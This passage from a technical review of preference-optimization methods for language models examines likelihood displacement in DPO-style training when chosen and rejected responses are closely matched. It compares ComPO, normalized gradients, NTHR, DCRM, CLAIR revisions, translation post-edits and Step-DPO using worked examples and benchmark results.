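| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14% | 5.39% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59% | 35.79% | 22.9% | 23.1% |

ComPO's gains did not depend on excluding low-gap pairs from DPO. With 3,300 random vectors per step, ComPO brought Mistral-7B Instruct to 27.14% when DPO had skipped those pairs and to 27.03% when DPO had used them. The extra training stage evidently helped, but the main experiments do not include a ComPO run on high-gap pairs, which would show whether the small gap mattered.

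Unlike the MixDPO and uncertainty experiments, this work tracked log-probabilities, but only for the two pairs mentioned earlier. The changes were tiny. DPO often moves log-probabilities by tens of units, so we can't infer much about a full run from these changes.

A newer online version also has the model generate responses during training. It takes smaller steps as the model drifts away from the reference, and it returns to pairs that recently passed the 20% test. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the length-adjusted win rate was 15.28% with DPO, 16.20% with the original ComPO and 18.57% with the online version. For Gemma-3-4B, the rates were 38.30%, 40.00% and 42.55%.

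ComPO needs little memory but a lot of computation. Testing 600 random vectors on Mistral-7B took about 50 seconds on 30 GPUs. At that speed, 100 pairs with 1,600 vectors each would take almost four hours, and UltraFeedback has about 60,000 pairs.

### Rescaling the two gradients

With enough small random changes, ComPO's sum points in the direction c/‖c‖ − r/‖r‖ before its small entries are set to zero, because the successful changes lie symmetrically around that direction. Yuan and colleagues had already suggested following this direction directly with normalized preference optimization, which divides each response's gradient by its norm before subtracting the rejected gradient from the chosen one.

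To see why this works, write a general step as x·c − y·r, where x and y are positive weights. The chosen response becomes more likely if

c·r < (x/y) ‖c‖²

and the rejected response becomes less likely if

c·r < (y/x) ‖r‖²

Raising x relative to y makes it easier for the chosen response to gain but harder for the rejected response to lose. In the train example, the chosen response gains if x/y is above 1.24, and the rejected response loses if x/y is below 2.62. Ordinary DPO has a ratio of 1, so the chosen response does not gain.

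Normalizing sets x/y to ‖r‖/‖c‖, or 1.80 in this example. Both conditions then become c·r < ‖c‖‖r‖, which holds for any two vectors that do not point in exactly the same direction. The changes, up to a common factor, are

change in chosen = ‖c‖ (1 − cosine)

change in rejected = −‖r‖ (1 − cosine)

With normalized gradients, a small step on a pair can no longer lower the probability of its chosen response, but the step shrinks as the two gradients align. The model learns nothing from a pair with a chosen gradient of (2, 0) and a rejected gradient of (2.1, 0). The gradients from a shared opening also no longer cancel. If the full rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, the net effect is to raise the opening's probability, which would probably do no harm in a correct answer.

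Yuan and colleagues proposed this method without testing it. It would require a separate gradient for each response, whereas ordinary training computes one gradient for a whole batch. The guarantee also covers only one pair at a time, so updates from other pairs could still lower the chosen response's probability.

The closest evidence comes from existing losses that give the chosen response more weight. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries with several losses and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO tended to lower both, while SPPO, whose ratio x/y is above 1, raised the chosen and lowered the rejected. Four losses with extra terms that protect or raise the chosen response's probability also made it more likely. SimPO adjusts only for length, so its ratio equals DPO's for a near-identical pair of equal length.

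### Training on the words that differ

Shared words cause the fall in the train example, so another option is to leave them out of the loss. Yuan and colleagues outlined such a method, sparse preference optimization. Each token gets a learnable weight, and only tokens with weights above a threshold count toward the margin. A penalty on the number of tokens kept pushes the model to rely on a few important ones, ideally "noon" and "midnight".

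They did not test this method either, and training with the proposed loss may not select the right tokens. At the start of training, the model and its reference give every token the same probability, so keeping or dropping a token does not change the margin. Only the penalty then affects the weights, and it pushes them toward dropping every token. Later, the model can lower the loss by dropping tokens in the chosen response that have lost probability. The displacement would still occur, but the loss would no longer reflect it.

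Saini and colleagues' version of DPO avoids this problem by ignoring a fixed list of frequent tokens. But a fixed list would miss shared words such as "platform", and it could remove a short word that changes the meaning of a response, such as "not".

### Reducing the penalty on correct steps

Deng and colleagues developed a method for GRPO that calculates which tokens to protect. It compares each token of an incorrect answer with the correct answers to the same question:

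1. For each token in an incorrect answer, estimate how much penalizing it would lower the log-probabilities of the correct answers. The estimate adds up, over all tokens in the correct answers, the inner product of the hidden embeddings times the inner product of the prediction errors. The researchers call it the negative token hidden reward (NTHR).
2. For each correct answer, make the same calculation for its own tokens and take the average. This measures how much raising a typical token in that answer helps the correct answers.
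3. Use the smallest of these averages as the threshold, multiplied by a scale factor that is normally 1.
4. For every incorrect token above the threshold, multiply the penalty by η = 2|0.5 − p|, where p is the share of correct answers. Other tokens keep the full penalty.

When half the answers in a group are correct, η is 0 and the selected tokens get no penalty. When seven out of eight are correct, η is 0.75, so the penalty falls by only a quarter. This fits oddly with the theory, which predicts the most interference from similar incorrect answers when most of the group is correct. The researchers chose the formula partly to avoid rewarding easy questions too much.

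To see whether NTHR reduces lazy likelihood displacement, they first repeated their one-update test with the penalty on selected tokens removed completely. Correct answers did better than under ordinary GRPO on every question shown, for all three models. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little, so the choice of tokens matters. This test is the most direct evidence that reweighting can protect correct answers.

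For full training runs, the researchers report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72% | 12.66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96% | 28.48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14% | 41.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.80% | 39.60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88% | 36.30% |

The average improved in every row, but by less than 2.5 points, and the largest model has only 3 billion parameters. That model's gain came mostly from AMC, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the model solved five more. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it solved five fewer. Its accuracy on olympiad problems also fell, from 29.9% to 26.8%. The average counts each benchmark equally, so an AMC problem affects it 12.5 times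 as much as a MATH500 problem.

Using η to weaken the penalty on every token in the incorrect answers reduced Qwen2.5-Math's average accuracy to 40.00%, below ordinary GRPO. Applying η only to selected tokens gave between 41.50% and 41.94%, depending on the scale factor. Setting η to 1 − p, which weakens the penalty more when more answers are correct, raised this model's accuracy to 42.66% but gave only 34.68% for Qwen2.5-3B.

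NTHR adds little computation because GRPO already runs the model over every answer. NTHR took 22 of the 522 seconds in an average training step for Qwen2.5-Math.

The same calculation could work for a DPO pair, with the chosen response as the only correct answer. In the train example, suppose the hidden embeddings have length 1, match at corresponding positions and are perpendicular otherwise. Each of the 30 shared tokens in the rejected response's ending then scores 0.09, "midnight" scores −0.36, and the threshold is 1.89/31, or about 0.06. The method would select all the shared tokens and leave the full penalty on "midnight". With one correct answer out of two, η is 0, so the shared tokens would get no penalty, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. If the model were nearly certain of the ending, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, each shared token would score 0.0004,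 and none would reach the threshold. Their penalty wouldn't need to be reduced, because the chosen response would already gain probability under ordinary DPO.

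## When closely matched pairs are good training data

Filtering and reweighting are meant to limit the harm that similar pairs can do. Other researchers create similar pairs on purpose, because when two responses differ only in the behavior being trained, the pair isolates what the model should change.

If the chosen and rejected answers about a train differ only in that one says "noon" and the other "midnight", the model can only learn about the time. If the rejected answer were instead a chatty paragraph with bullet points and the wrong time, the model could lower the loss just as readily by learning to avoid chattiness or bullet points, since DPO rewards any change that widens the margin between the two answers.

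Huang and Goyal found two cases where this seems to have happened. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to prefer answers by Gemma-2-9B-IT to answers by the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct, which used fewer emojis and less formatting. Of the ten tokens that became most frequent in the trained model's answers, five were emoji tokens, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%. They also trained the same original model to prefer human solutions to GSM8K problems over its own. Its accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%, and it began to repeat nonsensical calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model wrote more digits too. Huang and Goyal did not report the chosen responses' log-probabilities, so likelihood displacement can't be ruled out as another cause.

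### Dividing the quality gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal's measure of a pair's usefulness, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), has this formula:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

Here r is the reward margin, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the log-probability gap under the reference model. Reward margins in their data averaged only 0.01 to 0.04, a range where the numerator is about r/4. Halving the distance therefore raises the score about as much as doubling the reward margin.

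For example, a pair with e = 300 and p = 60 has a denominator of 361. A near-identical pair with e = 1 and p = 3 has a denominator of 5, so with the same reward margin it scores 72 times as high. DCRM would therefore favor keeping such pairs, ranking them highest, while the length-normalized CHES filter would tend to remove them early.

In some of their UltraFeedback datasets, both responses came from one model. In others, the responses came from two different models, and either a reward model picked the better one or the stronger model's response always counted as chosen. The researchers then trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT with ordinary DPO.

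A dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate. On MT-Bench, the correlation was only 0.20. Closer pairs went with better results on AlpacaEval, where the correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone and −0.55 for the log-probability gap. For the reward margin, it was 0.43. These figures don't separate the effect of similarity from that of the responses' source. Among the LLaMA-2 datasets, the model's own responses had by far the smallest log-probability gap, and training a model on its own responses may help for reasons other than similarity.

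In a second experiment, the researchers held the source fixed. For each prompt, they selected from an existing pool of responses either the pair with the widest reward margin or the pair with the highest DCRM.

| Model trained | Source of responses | Edit distance: widest margin | Highest DCRM | Win rate: widest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 427 | 370 | 22.36% | 22.41% |
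| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral | 526 | 410 | 15.49% | 17.42% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 495 | 458 | 16.20% | 16.82% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Itself | 434 | 356 | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral | 526 | 339 | 19.43% | 21.73% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 495 | 374 | 21.72% | 24.53% |
| Gemma-2B | Itself | 229 | 197 | 27.03% | 28.08% |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral | 526 | 342 | 22.96% | 26.71% |
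| Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral | 515 | 393 | 24.41% | 26.14% |

In all nine comparisons, the responses within DCRM pairs had a smaller average quality gap and were closer together, yet training on them produced a higher length-adjusted win rate. Arena-Hard scores rose in seven of the nine. These comparisons are the best evidence that closeness itself can help, because the prompts and the pool of responses stayed the same.

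Closeness helped much less when the quality gap was ignored. When the researchers picked the closest pairs from LLaMA-2's own responses without considering the reward margin, the win rate rose from 12.57% before training to 14.81%, compared with 22.41% for the full measure. Leaving out edit distance instead gave a win rate of 24.04%, higher than with the full measure, although the Arena-Hard score fell.

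### Revising the rejected response

One can write close pairs instead of searching a pool for them. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer, with instructions to improve it minimally and copy everything that needed no correction. They used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one, and called the method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

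"Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions" compares CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same prompts. In one of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response without seeing Llama's answer. CLAIR's chosen responses also come from GPT-4 Turbo, so comparing the two datasets helps separate the effect of close matching from the effect of using a stronger model.

The researchers trained Llama on each dataset for 18 passes and tested it after every pass on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, after any pass. Overlap is the number of tokens the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

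| Chosen response | Overlap | Edit distance, characters | DPO: June | DPO: August | APO-zero: June | APO-zero: August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Better of two other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

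With ordinary DPO, revisions beat new answers by 5.6 points on the June version and 8.2 on the August version. But they did not beat pairs of Llama's own answers, and they did clearly worse than those pairs on the June version. CLAIR beat every other dataset with APO-zero, a modified loss that the same researchers designed to raise the chosen response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's. It also narrowly beat the others with KTO, which treats each response as a separate example, gaining 3.75 points on the June version and 5.80 on the August version.

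APO-zero weights the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses separately. If a response's implicit reward is R, its weight is proportional to σ(R)(1 − σ(R)), which is largest at zero. Both rewards start at zero, so the first step points in the same direction as a DPO step and can also lower the chosen response's probability. The weights diverge as the rejected response's reward falls further below zero than the chosen response's. If the implicit rewards reach −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen gradient gets 4.4 times the weight of the rejected gradient. In the train example with a 30-token ending, any ratio above 1.24 makes the chosen response more likely.

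D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Under DPO, the implicit rewards were high at first, like those under APO-zero, but later became low, like those under APO-down, a companion loss meant to make both responses less likely. This happened on every dataset, so it was not specific to closely matched pairs.

The log-probabilities also moved in much the same way for revisions and for new answers, even though the benchmark results were very different. The paper's explanation is that training exploits any difference between the responses, and most of the differences in CLAIR pairs are real improvements.

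*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that widening the contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because it tends to improve the chosen ones. In the paper's experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference.

This does not easily explain CLAIR's advantage over new answers. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the new answers raised the score on the August version by 5.05 points and the revisions raised it by 2.70. The new answers were therefore at least as good as the revisions for the model to imitate, but they hurt performance when paired with Llama's answers. Pan and colleagues' theory also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, whereas a revision depends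 on the answer it corrects.

### Human corrections to translations

Translation companies already produce revised pairs, because human editors correct machine translations before publication. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used the corrected translation as the chosen response and the machine's version as the rejected one. Its dataset had 7,000 English–German examples and 9,290 English–Russian ones. Editors had left 6% of the German translations and 57% of the Russian ones unchanged.

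The researchers trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, with IPO instead of DPO and tested several combinations of IPO and supervised fine-tuning. The scores below come from XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality. The last column shows how the log-probability of the corrected German translations changed on test data.

| Training | German score | Russian score | Corrected German translations |
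|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 | – |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 95.63 | 95.29 | Rose |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | Fell slightly |
| IPO with an SFT term | 95.67 | 95.55 | Stayed close to the start |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | Rose |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO with an SFT term | 95.91 | 95.85 | Rose |

IPO alone made both German versions less likely, yet the model's translations improved about as much as with fine-tuning. On Russian, IPO alone did much worse than fine-tuning, but the original model often translated the instruction instead of the source sentence, and fine-tuning could teach it the task directly. The best results for both languages came from the method that raised the corrected translation's probability both before and during preference training.

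Fine-tuning only on the corrected translations also made the uncorrected ones more likely, and in Russian the uncorrected versions gained more. For one small fine-tuning step on a single pair, the uncorrected version can gain more only if c·r exceeds ‖c‖², which is also the condition for a preference step to lower the chosen response's probability. The Russian result does not prove that this condition held within each pair, because much of the gain came from learning to translate at all. Berger and colleagues suggested, but did not measure, that the two versions lie close together in the model's hidden representation, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

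They also pointed out a problem with pairs that share a long opening. IPO aims to increase the margin by the same amount for every pair, which is 5 under their formula and settings. If two translations differ only in their last word, the whole increase has to come from that word, whereas in a pair with many differences it can be spread across them.

### Pairs that differ from one step on

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) built pairs for mathematics that share a correct opening and then differ in a single step. They collected wrong solutions from the model and found the first error in each by hand or with GPT-4. The model then continued from the last correct step until some continuations reached the right answer. The first step of a successful continuation became the chosen response, and the faulty step became the rejected one.

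In one example, the shared opening of the solution correctly reaches −2505, and the next step is to find the equivalent positive number modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30, but the sum is 15. The chosen step divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The two steps use different methods and wording, so the pair is similar almost entirely because of the shared opening.

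Step-DPO applies the ordinary DPO formula to these steps and treats the opening as part of the prompt. Including the opening in both responses would give the same loss, because its log-probability would cancel from the margin. The benefit must therefore come from the choice of pairs. Training no longer penalizes correct early steps that the two solutions word differently, and the responses leave out later text, which could otherwise lose probability.

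Lai and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairs using 5,000 examples of each. On MATH, Qwen2-7B scored 54.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. For Qwen2-72B, the scores were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. The test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between DPO and Step-DPO could be due to chance for the smaller model but is more convincing for the larger one.

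*GPO* (2025), which concentrates training on critical steps, reports a similar advantage. Its version of DPO scored 1.1 to 6.7 points above ordinary DPO on all seven measures. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea beyond the first incorrect step by giving every step a reward.

Lai and colleagues report that the reward margin grew larger under Step-DPO than under DPO, but they do not report the chosen steps' log-probabilities. The margin can grow whether the chosen step becomes more or less likely. Their loss had no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, though the models in this comparison had already been through SFT.

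Their results also complicate the case for having a stronger model write the revisions. Qwen2-7B scored 55.1% when GPT-4 corrected the faulty steps and 55.8% when it supplied its own correct steps. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability Qwen2-7B assigns to GPT-4's wording, which is hard to raise. The difference is small, but CLAIR pairs have the same imbalance. Llama assigned a high probability to its own answers and a low one to GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which may help explain why the pairs worked better with APO-zero than with DPO.

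### Reconciling the evidence

The four studies differ in ways that matter for displacement.

| Study | Loss | Extra support for the chosen response | Chosen log-probabilities | Where the responses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Goyal | DPO | None | Not reported | Throughout |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | DPO, APO and others | In some runs | Tracked on held-out pairs | At scattered points |
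| Berger and colleagues | IPO | In all but one type of preference run | Tracked, including on test data | Wherever the editor made changes |
| Lai and colleagues | DPO | Fine-tuning beforehand | Not reported | From one step to the end |

Similar pairs may be useful when one response is clearly better and harmful when neither is, which would reconcile these results. Huang and Goyal's result for the closest pairs, which were selected without regard to quality, supports this explanation. So does the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where in most pairs both responses were refusals.

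Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of a small quality gap more directly. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and made one pair from the best and worst, and another from the two closest in quality. Adding the closely rated pairs to DPO training made translations worse and kept the model closer to the reference model. Adding such pairs also lowered performance in a similar experiment on summaries. Closely rated translations may share little wording, so these results are evidence about the effect of similar quality, not similar text.

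A clear quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses can explain why training on a pair improves benchmark scores, but it does not keep the chosen response's probability from falling, because the formula for a training step contains no measure of quality. The gap affects what the model gains from the pair, and that gain may justify some displacement.

Another possible explanation is where the two responses differ. In the simplified analysis by Yuan and colleagues, a shared opening cancels out, while a shared ending can lose probability. Step-level pairs share only an opening, so they should show less displacement than revisions or post-edits, which often continue with the same words after a change. The better results for Step-DPO fit this prediction but don't test it, because nobody reported the chosen steps' log-probabilities.

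The effect on a shared ending also depends on which response the ending was written for. In CLAIR pairs, Llama wrote the original text and GPT-4 Turbo copied parts of it into the revision. Llama may assign the copied text a higher probability after its own wording than after the corrected wording. If so, the analysis predicts that training raises the probability of the shared ending in the chosen response.

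A developer could test both ideas by adding the same ending to both responses in each step-level pair, or by inserting errors at different points in correct solutions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which creates rejected solutions with errors at chosen steps and would supply suitable data. The comparison remains open in recent work. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (November 2026) corrects short spans of a model's reasoning and trains only on the corrections. It describes a DPO version in which the original and corrected spans follow the same opening, but leaves testing it to future work.

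The two bodies of evidence also measure different outcomes, and the chosen response's probability can fall without making the model worse, as Berger and colleagues' German results clearly show. Lowering that probability can improve the model if it can already write a better response. In the off-policy dataset that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, a model weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses, and the best loss was APO-down, which lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses.

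Displacement may still have limited the gains from CLAIR pairs. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, APO-zero beat DPO on these pairs by 4.6 points on the June version of the benchmark and 1.6 on the August version. APO-zero also gave the chosen responses higher implicit rewards. But it differs from DPO in how fast training slows down as well as in how it weights the two responses, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the chosen responses' probability alone.

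The pairs in these studies are also less alike than their descriptions suggest. CLAIR pairs differ by an average of 1,108 characters, or about 250 tokens. Huang and Goyal's closest dataset averaged 197 token edits per pair. By contrast, the two responses in Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment differed in one word, and the chosen response lost probability. Chat responses that differ in a few hundred tokens can be better training data than those that differ in five hundred, even if displacement is severe for pairs that differ in only one or two.
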